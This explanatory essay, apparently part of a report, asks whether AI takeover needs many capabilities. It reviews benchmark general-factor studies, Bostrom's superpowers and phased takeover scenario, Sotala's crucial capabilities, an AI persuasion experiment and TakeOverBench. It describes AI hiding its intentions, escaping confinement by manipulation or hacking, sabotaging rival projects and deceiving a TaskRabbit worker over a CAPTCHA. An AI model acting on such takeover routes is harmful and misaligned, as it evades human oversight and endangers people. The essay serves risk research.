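Researchers call a dimension a general factor when it accounts for most of the variation in scores and every test contributes to it positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. The first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Psychologists still disagree about whether it reflects a single cause or summarises many overlapping skills.

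The general factor doesn't measure how high the scores are. Model D is the best in the table at everything, but it scores only 20% on persuasion. If we added 50 points to every model's persuasion score, all the correlations and the 89% would stay the same.

### How much the first component accounts for

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected benchmark scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation in those nineteen models' scores.

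Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard whose operator tests every model in the same way. The sample covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Among the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance.

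Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the figure at only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video, spatial puzzles and computer control, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. No single percentage is correct, because adding tests that resemble those already in the set can raise the figure.

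Much of the common variation in benchmark scores comes from models' release dates. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, two unrelated capabilities will correlate across AI models if both improve every year. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates.

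When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When he adjusted for release date, that factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero.

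Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from an older leaderboard and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the common variation. This factor partly tracked the models' number of parameters (adjustable values). Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. When he let scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the dominant factor split into two of similar size. The split appeared whether or not he included model size, so the curve seems to be responsible. The number of factors researchers find therefore depends partly on the statistical model they choose.

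The trend over time matters to the weakest-link argument. If every capability improves each year because developers work on all of them, the capabilities still arrive closer together than they would by chance. Subtracting the trend instead shows whether a model that is ahead of its time in one capability is also ahead in the others. The adjusted figures suggest that it usually is.

### Reasoning models and the fall of the general factor

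The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the weakening of the general factor after developers began to release reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer split the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. The first component accounts for 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following six months and 64% from September 2024. He concludes that AI systems are becoming more specialised, although a general factor still dominates.

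If he is right, a capability on a dangerous route could increasingly lag behind the rest. But the last period contains only four models. Krakauer shuffled his scores at random to see how large the first component could be by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached about 64% in one shuffle out of twenty, and with four models it would do so more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor. Krakauer calls the result for this period descriptive.

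The earlier decline has better support. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of these periods. Each period's seven models were released within about a year of one another, so the trend over time matters less, but seven is a very small sample. The tests had also become easier for the best models. Once most models score near the maximum, chance differences make up more of the remaining variation and correlations fall.

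Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain between test scores after he removes the first component. Most are negative, which he interprets as trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming. But the method produces negative correlations automatically. Once the general level is removed, a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The remaining positive correlations, between competition maths and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

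To test for extra dimensions, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three separate factors accounted for 81%. This small advantage held up statistically with the prediction methods that worked best but disappeared with methods that use decision trees. His data support only one factor under the conventional statistical rule, which he had chosen in advance.

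A model's general level of capability is therefore a good guide to its score on another benchmark of a familiar kind. The remaining differences among its capabilities may still matter a great deal when a route to catastrophe requires several of them at once, because a model can fall short on one requirement even if a single average predicts most of its scores well.

### Deep and contingent explanations

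Epoch AI's analysis also found a second component, which was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and the hardest maths. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models were all Anthropic's Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension dominates the scores, and benchmark data look much the same under either. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

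The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if models improved across tasks without it. Neither fact is conclusive, since specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks.

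The two explanations have different consequences for the weakest-link argument. If the deep explanation is right, a company that only wants a model to program better also gets one that hacks and plans better, and no important capability lags for long unless it is much harder than the others. If the contingent explanation is right, a capability that nobody pays for could lag for many years, and someone who did want it could close the gap by investing in it.

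The contingent explanation therefore helps a sceptic more, provided that some necessary capability has no buyers. It is hard to name such a capability for an autonomous takeover, because companies already want systems that can plan projects, find software flaws, persuade customers and make money. If the contingent explanation is right, demand may still improve all four, although there is no reason for them to reach dangerous levels at the same time.

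### AI models and people on the same scales

AI models can share a strong general factor and still have jagged profiles compared with people, because the factor describes differences between models. If every model were brilliant at chemistry and poor at visual puzzles, and the better models were a little better at both, scores on the two would be highly correlated across models, but each model would still be very uneven by human standards.

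The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first put people and models on a single scale, and cautioned that a model at "Domain Expert" level had only matched experts' accuracy on closed-ended test questions. A single scale could not fit both groups, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions almost impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern.

In late August 2026 the Lab therefore produced a model with four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The model also includes nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The best AI models rank above every human tier on scientific knowledge. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the best AI model scores 95%, experts in the relevant field score 81%, and highly educated people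 from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The Lab adds that these tests mostly reward breadth of recall and do not show that AI can do scientific research.

The best models are probably better than average people but worse than human experts at fluid intelligence, which mostly means solving abstract visual puzzles. The Lab expects them to reach expert level by spring 2027 if the recent trend continues. The models' agentic capabilities are at about the level of a skilled generalist. Results from older question-answering tests are weak evidence about current systems, because nobody has run the most typical of these tests on the newest models.

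The comparison with experts on puzzles is weaker than it looks. The Lab's table of human scores has results for average people and science graduates, but none for experts on the three tests that best define that axis. The statistical model assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, which is plausible but unmeasured. The placement of people also varies between runs of the model, and in four of the ten runs the best AI systems still rank below the average person on puzzles.

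People and models can differ in how they fail as well as in how often. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models and small groups of people the same psychological tests. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. People mainly had trouble remembering their earlier moves. Models received a full record of their own moves and still failed to use it, particularly when the boxes appeared in an image. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

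Such failures delay a catastrophe only if a dangerous route needs the missing skill. An attacker who works through text commands may never need to interpret a picture of boxes. Superhuman scores in science are also weak evidence of danger, since recalling facts about chemistry is only part of making a weapon.

### Whether strong skills compensate for weak ones

The four-axis model also bears on the weakest-link argument's second premise, that strength in one capability does not make up for weakness in another. The Lab tried several formulas for how skills combine into a test score. Suppose a test needs two skills, at levels θ₁ and θ₂. Leaving out lucky guesses and the different weights that a test can give to each skill, the compensatory version is

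$$\text{score} = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d)$$

where d is the test's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The skills go into the curve as a sum, so a high θ₁ offsets a low θ₂. In the non-compensatory version, each skill has its own curve, and the results multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring model:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\theta_1 - d_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - d_2)$$

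If a test-taker has levels of 3 and −3 and every difficulty is 0, the compensatory formula gives a score of 50%, while the non-compensatory formula gives 95% times 5%, or a little under 5%.

The Lab used the compensatory version for its results because the non-compensatory one did not converge, meaning that the computer never settled on a stable set of estimates. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. For several reasons, this evidence does not show that AI capabilities compensate for one another or that the weakest-link argument fails.

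Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. Even the compensatory version did not give stable estimates until the Lab added assumptions about the order of the human tiers and about improvement within each family of AI models. The non-compensatory version is harder still to estimate, because a model could fail a test for lack of any one of several skills, and the score alone can't identify which one.

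The general factor makes the two formulas even harder to tell apart, because they give clearly different results only for test-takers who are strong in one skill and weak in another. If the skills always rise together, both formulas produce an S-shaped curve, and adjusting their difficulty and steepness makes the two curves almost identical. The closer AI models come to having a single general ability, the less we can learn from their scores about whether one skill substitutes for another.

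Benchmarks also average over many questions. If half the questions in a chemistry exam require knowledge of reactions and half require reading diagrams, a model that knows every reaction but can't read a diagram scores 50%, the same as a model that is mediocre at both. The total score makes the exam look compensatory, although knowledge of reactions didn't help with any of the diagrams. The Lab used total scores for each benchmark, so its model could not detect this.

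A dangerous route fails if any necessary step fails, whereas strong answers on an exam can make up for weak ones. Someone who has to break into a network and then move money out of it will fail if they can't move the money, however well they broke in. Researchers could learn more by giving tasks that need two skills at once to systems that are strong in only one, and recording where each attempt fails.

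### Different heights on one scale

Suppose that the deep explanation is completely right and one number describes everything an AI system can do. Its capabilities could still become dangerous many years apart. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* sets out the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model:

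$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI draws a separate curve for each benchmark, with its own D and α.

If a capability behaves like a benchmark, we can turn the formula around and ask how much general capability a system needs to succeed a proportion p of the time:

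$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The invented figures below assume that general capability is 100 at the start of 2027 and rises by 10 points a year.

| Capability | Difficulty D | Steepness α | Success rate needed | C needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 110 | 0.5 | 50% | 110 | start of 2028 |
| Help with laboratory work | 110 | 0.1 | 95% | 139 | late 2030 |
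| Acquiring resources | 170 | 0.5 | 50% | 170 | start of 2034 |

Models would rank in the same order on all three capabilities, giving a perfect rank correlation, but they would still cross the last threshold six years after the first. The first two capabilities are equally difficult, but help with laboratory work arrives almost three years later because it has to be more reliable and improves less steeply.

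The sceptic's argument works even if capabilities rise together, as long as one capability has a much higher threshold than the others and every route to catastrophe needs it. But if there is a strong general factor, the resulting delay depends heavily on the overall speed of progress. If general capability rose by 20 points a year instead of 10, the six-year gap would shrink to three.

Forecasts of this kind also depend on how the scale is built. The essay argues that the distance between two scores on the index comes largely from the assumed S-shaped curve, and that other curves could fit the data equally well. Stretching part of the scale would change a forecast that extends a straight line into the future, but not the order in which models pass the thresholds or the dates when they have already passed them.

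### Capabilities outside the benchmarks

The thresholds that matter most for an autonomous takeover may be in capabilities that these studies did not measure. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover scientific and general knowledge, programming, physics, long documents, following instructions, and work such as professional assignments and handling customer requests. None is designed to measure whether a model can persuade someone who resists, acquire its own money and computing power, or do anything physical. Krakauer's core benchmarks are even narrower. Epoch AI's set includes Factorio, a computer game about building factories, but a model can succeed in the game without getting anyone to sign a contract or lend it money.

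The general factor in all of these benchmark studies comes almost entirely from tasks on a computer, though it is possible to include physical work. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has developed indicators that compare the capabilities of both AI and robots with human skills.

An untested capability may not follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between models' scores on their image-based reasoning puzzles and the models' averages on eleven standard benchmarks. The puzzle scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on another test of abstract visual reasoning, so they were not just random. The first correlation comes from only ten models and the second from only six, but together they show how a set of similar benchmarks can miss a separate ability.

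Persuasion might follow general capability closely, because it draws on language and knowledge that the benchmarks cover. Acquiring resources seems less likely to do so, because it depends on whether banks, employers and computing companies will deal with an AI system, and a system can't overcome their refusal just by becoming better at maths.

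## Bostrom's six superpowers and whether one capability is enough

Persuasion and the acquisition of resources, which benchmarks hardly cover, both appear on an older list of what an AI would need to take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew it up in *Superintelligence* (2014). It contains six "cognitive superpowers":

1. Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
2. Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
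3. Social manipulation: gaining support, steering what people do and talking its way out of human control.
4. Hacking: stealing computing power, money and infrastructure, or breaking out of confinement.
5. Technology research: creating weapons, surveillance systems or space transport.
6. Economic productivity: making money to spend on the takeover.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he expects AI systems to have very uneven skills, and some narrow skills could produce others. An AI that is very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. If so, the first superpower to arrive may matter more than the last. This view is closer to the opposite of a weakest-link argument, although a reader could take the list of six superpowers for one.

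### Stronger than the rest of the world combined

Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if its capability in that area substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacks better than any living person does not have a hacking superpower if the world's security teams can still keep it out.

Because the standard is relative, an AI can lose a superpower without getting any worse if someone else builds an equally good system and uses it for defence. For the same reason, beating individual experts in a test, even by a wide margin, can't establish that an AI has a superpower.

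Bostrom also describes a second, much lower bar. He imagines an agent that is patient, careful about risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. He thinks human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to take over much of the accessible universe in the long run, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. The main difference between the two bars is the opposition, so how many capabilities an AI needs depends heavily on who resists it and how well.

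### The takeover scenario phase by phase

Bostrom's scenario begins with a seed AI and has four phases. The last column shows where the six superpowers come in.

| Phase | What happens | Superpowers used |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a seed AI, which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself | None yet |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI does most of the work of improving itself, and its intelligence explodes | Intelligence amplification, which may produce any others it lacks |
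| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its intentions and escapes if it has to | Strategizing for the plan, social manipulation or hacking for the escape, hacking or economic productivity for resources |
| Overt implementation | The AI no longer needs to hide and carries out its plan, perhaps killing people at the outset | Technology research for weapons, strategizing against any remaining opposition |

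Each phase depends on the one before, but an AI can complete the third in more than one way. If it can't persuade someone to release it, it may be able to escape by hacking, and it can steal money or earn it.

The plan depends mostly on the second phase. If that phase succeeds, the AI enters the third phase with every superpower it needs. Otherwise, it has only the skills its developers gave it, and any missing superpower may stop the plan.

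Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance, but Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

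*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. It argues that a system with intelligence in the first sense would have all six superpowers almost by definition, but a rapid explosion would be unlikely because self-improvement would have to raise many separate abilities rather than one quantity. A single quantity could grow explosively, but a system with a lot of it might still be bad at manipulating people.

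A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning. The general factor in benchmark scores partly supports this, though it may only reflect what developers pay for. The critique weakens the claim that the other superpowers follow automatically from the first, but it doesn't rule out an AI that acquires its missing skills more slowly, one at a time.

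### One superpower at a time

Suppose an AI has exactly one superpower and is as good as an ordinary professional at the other five.

An AI with intelligence amplification could keep writing better AI software until it hit another limit. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. Kaj Sotala partly agrees. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he notes that an AI that needs people to make its hardware can improve only as fast as they can make it. But he also describes a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has more computing power than existing software can exploit. One better algorithm could then allow thousands or millions of AIs to run on existing machines. How soon the AI would stall therefore depends on how much spare computing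 power it can access.

A superhuman strategist would know the best available plan but have only ordinary means of carrying it out. It could gain a great deal of influence by advising a government or a large company, because its client would supply the staff and the money. If nobody took its advice, it would have little power to act on its plans.

Social manipulation gives an AI access to other people's skills. An AI that could persuade almost anyone might recruit engineers, officials and investors. But it would still be limited by what those people could do. A virologist it recruited, for example, would need as long as before to run her experiments. Rules that require several people to approve a decision would also slow the AI, as would colleagues who told each other what it had said to them.

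Hacking could quickly produce money, secrets and computing power, and could damage many services at once. (AISI's simulated 32-step attack covers only a single network.) But banks can freeze stolen money, and operators can disconnect compromised machines. A hacker might shut down a country's power supply and be no closer to governing the country, so this superpower is better suited to a sub-existential catastrophe than to a takeover.

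An AI with only the technology superpower could design weapons, but somebody would still have to build and test them. Econlib (2013), a post about an earlier debate on superintelligence, objected that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. The objection matters most where theory is weak and experiments are slow, and less for software, which an AI can test on a computer.

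The reading group's liveliest argument was about economic productivity. One member feared an AI that only traded shares, because it might make trillions and spend them on research into more general and powerful AI. Another replied that people would close the stock markets for good before they tolerated such dominance. A third doubted that trading could earn more than some billions, and thought the AI would have to buy and run companies to earn more. Someone else worried more about an AI running a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

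### Exchanging one capability for another

Most of these AIs fail because they lack something that another superpower would provide, and the exchange argument is that they could trade for it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a commenter agreed that intelligence amplification seemed the most important superpower but thought that others might also be enough to set off a rapid rise in an AI's capabilities. An AI with the social superpower could get human AI researchers to help it. One with ordinary social skills and a lot of money, earned through business or stolen by hacking, could hire them. An AI that could invent things and had some ability to navigate the economy could sell its inventions. The commenter thought that none of this requires more than ordinary human strategy.

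The idea comes from an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 5* discusses. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do with the help of systems it builds. Two systems with very different strengths may have the same indirect reach if each could build the other.

The argument changes the date at which a capability counts as available. Let t(a) be the date at which an AI develops capability a, and let d(a, b) be the time it needs to obtain capability b by using a. Then b becomes available at

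$$t'(b) = \min_{a}\,\big[\,t(a) + d(a,b)\,\big]$$

where d(b, b) is zero, because an AI that already has b has nothing to wait for. Take the invented takeover route whose capabilities arrive in 2029 (hacking), 2031 (planning), 2033 (persuasion) and 2036 (acquiring resources). Without exchange, it opens in 2036. If a hacker can steal enough resources within a year, the route opens in 2033, and persuasion becomes the gating capability. If hacking can provide all three of the others within a year, it opens in 2030. But if every exchange takes ten years, it still opens in 2036.

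So weak links still exist under the exchange argument, but the waiting time depends on how quickly an AI can get a capability it lacks in some other way. That may be much harder to forecast than progress on a test.

The first drawback of an exchange is that it takes time. Another member of the reading group argued that an AI can't acquire every skill from books, because some take trial and error. Governments and companies also share sensitive information only with people they have come to trust. If the AI redesigned itself along the way, it might have to relearn some skills. A competing project could overtake it in the meantime.

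Exchanges also leave traces, such as payments, contracts, stolen accounts and people who remember a strange conversation. If an AI needs five exchanges and has an independent 80% chance of keeping each one secret, its chance of keeping them all secret is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Secrecy matters less when the AI's owner wants the exchange, as when a company has asked the AI to make money.

Factories can make only so many chips in a year, however fast an AI works, and an AI that still depends on human industry can't end that dependence just by spending money. Institutions can also change the rules, as in the stock market example. They may react too late, but they have a reason to act if an AI is visibly winning.

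Holden Karnofsky, who directed AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, thinks a takeover needs no superpower. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers AIs that have roughly human skills, are about as numerous as humans and aim to disempower humanity, and concludes that they would be a "civilization-level problem". Their numbers would substitute for superpowers, because a workforce of that size can hack, trade and do research at the same time.

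The argument works only if the AI's skills are human-like in every area. Copying a system multiplies its strengths, but every copy has the same gaps. A million copies of an AI that can't do laboratory work still can't do it, unless some of them find a way to acquire the skill or earn the money to hire someone who has it.

### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Sotala lowers the threshold for concern in a different way in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). In his view, superintelligence is worrying because it would include the capabilities needed for a takeover, so an AI with only those capabilities should be just as worrying. He calls them "crucial capabilities" and argues that they could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. In his summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights*, he gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare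 as examples and says that others no doubt exist.

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. Sotala adds the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed a large part of humanity and itself in the same attack would have had a major strategic advantage but never a decisive one.

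Sotala argues that the level a crucial capability must reach depends on the world's defences. Suppose an AI's skill at biological warfare is 40 on some scale and rises by 10 points a year, and 70 would be enough to overwhelm existing defences. If defences don't change, the AI reaches the threshold in three years. If they improve by 5 points a year, it takes six years, and if they improve by 10, it never reaches the threshold. A forecast based only on the AI's progress would give three years in every case.

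Authority can also lower the threshold. Someone who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. Sotala therefore pays as much attention to how an AI might get into a powerful position as to what it can do. In one of his scenarios, Google follows the product and strategy recommendations of a formally confined AI adviser, which never has to escape or raise its own money. The company becomes so successful that society can't stop it, and code written by the AI quietly sabotages rival projects.

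Rivalry between AIs could lead one to attempt a takeover earlier. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 50% chance in two years, provided no other AI takes over first. If it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that another AI will, it has a better chance if it acts now. It will probably fail, but the failed attempt may kill hundreds of millions of people. The weakest-link argument is about when an AI could succeed, and the first disaster may come well before then.

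Sotala doesn't say how high any of the thresholds is, and his categories are broad. "Biological warfare" covers designing a pathogen, producing it and releasing it, which may be three separate capabilities that AI acquires at different times. Published lists of dangerous capabilities divide these categories differently. A route that seems to need only one capability may therefore need several that nobody has listed separately.

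### Testing persuasion against experts

Persuasion is the superpower with the most direct experimental evidence. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and they later added a follow-up. The paper reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

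In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to rely on information.

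The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
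| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's lead held on all ten policy issues, and no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

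The AI's lead vanished when the researchers limited its replies to about the length and speed of the debaters' own. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, persuasion increased with the total number of claims, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

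The advantage therefore seems to come more from volume than from special insight into people. That makes it easy to reproduce at scale, but it may shrink where everyone gets the same speaking time. The study didn't test speech or face-to-face meetings.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small. At 21.3 pence per conversation, an AI would need about 4.7 million conversations to raise an extra £1 million.

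Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

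### From winning arguments to commanding institutions

An institution can magnify a small advantage in persuasion. Suppose a proposal needs five votes from a committee of nine people who all oppose it. An AI with a 48% chance of converting each member independently wins about 45% of the time. A human persuader with a 34% chance, the best rate in the study, wins about 16% of the time.

But powerful institutions rarely leave a large decision to one vote. If five such committees all had to agree, the AI would succeed less than 2% of the time. Committee members talk to one another, have jobs and reputations to protect, and hear opposing arguments. Changing someone's opinion about UK policy in a paid survey is probably much easier than persuading a general to disobey orders. And since most of the effect wore off within months, an AI that needed people's lasting obedience might have to keep persuading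 them.

These systems don't have a superpower by Bostrom's standard. They beat experts one at a time, but a superpower has to exceed everyone else's combined efforts, including those of opponents using the same AI models. The study is better evidence that they meet Sotala's lower bar, because an AI may need to persuade only a few people who control something important. But the experiments used strangers with little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Employees of a laboratory or a bank usually get their instructions from people they know and trust.

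The researchers also recruited the listeners, paid them for their time and set the AI's goal, all of which an AI acting alone would have to manage for itself. Outside a study, an AI first has to reach the right person through platforms that check who is using them, and then hold that person's attention. A campaign or company that already has an audience can solve both problems for it. Hackenburg and colleagues find the consequences of AI persuasion hard to predict. It could give more power to whoever has access to the best systems, or to the developers who decide which positions their models will argue for, but cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

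## The 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities and the routes a list can miss

Bostrom drew up his list of superpowers with a superintelligence in mind. Researchers who test existing AI models also need to know what to look for, and Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, gave them a list of nine dangerous capabilities:

1. Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading detection afterwards.
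2. Deception: making people believe false things and keeping track of what to hide.
3. Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
4. Political strategy: gaining and using influence among many competing actors.
5. Weapons acquisition: getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
6. Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles and opponents.
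7. AI development: building new AI systems or improving existing ones.
8. Situational awareness: knowing that it is an AI model, and whether people are training, testing or using it.
9. Self-proliferation: escaping, earning money and renting computers on which to run more AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social disruption. They expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the nine capabilities, and they leave finding the most dangerous combinations to further research.

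They also say that a user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing capability. The list's definition of weapons acquisition includes such help, since it covers a model that could assemble a biological weapon with human assistance. Evaluators saw a small example when they tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. They used the model to write deceptive messages asking a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

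The nine capabilities are therefore worth testing for, but a route to catastrophe may need only some of them, and it may also need things that are not on the list. Shevlane and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive and left out general skills such as browsing the web and understanding text. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it has harmful goals. To apply this rule, an evaluator has to know which combinations of capabilities are enough.

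### From capabilities to takeover scenarios

The website TakeOverBench, a project of PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tries to fill this gap. PauseAI campaigns for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and the Observatory informs the public about existential risks. They matched public benchmarks to the capabilities on the 2023 list and linked those capabilities to four takeover scenarios. The scenario of takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven capabilities, takeover by persuasion and manipulation requires six, takeover by collusion requires three, and takeover by self-improvement requires only one.

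In the collusion scenario, several AI systems in powerful positions coordinate to gain control. They need situational awareness, political strategy and long-horizon planning. The self-improvement scenario requires only one capability, AI development. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* describes autonomy, resources and influence as results of self-improvement, much as Bostrom does with intelligence amplification.

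These are the scores that TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page gave in April 2026 for the capabilities in the two scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | What the benchmark tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Situational awareness | Knowledge about itself and its circumstances | 85% |
| Collusion | Political strategy | Forecasting | 23% |
| Collusion | Long-horizon planning | Length of task a model can complete | 12% |
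| Self-improvement | AI development | Machine-learning competitions | 61% |

In the collusion scenario, which capability is the weakest link depends on the length of task that the site treats as enough for a takeover. Long-horizon planning is the weakest link at 12%, but that score is a share of 40 hours. Until January 2026 the site used eight hours. On that scale the same model would score about 60%, and political strategy would be the weakest link at 23%. The site's makers changed the figure after a commenter objected that METR, the research organisation behind the measure, did not consider eight hours enough. Another comment described METR's 40 hours as an initial guess at a warning threshold.

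In the self-improvement scenario, an AI that is excellent at AI research still needs computers to train its successors on, and people who either don't notice or don't object. The scenario therefore doesn't clearly refute the weakest-link argument, even though it seems to require only one capability. A developer might deliberately provide everything else the AI needs, and the list is complete only in that case. The benchmark is also a weak proxy, since winning a competition with a fixed dataset and a clear score is much easier than improving on the best AI models in the world.

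PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledge several of these problems. They say that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are or how to measure them reliably, that academics have paid little attention to how a takeover could happen, and that many benchmarks lack results for the latest models. The site's persuasion score, for example, was 13 months old. It comes from a game in which the model tries to get an unsuspecting partner to say a particular word, and it is much less informative than the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The site has no benchmark for deception.

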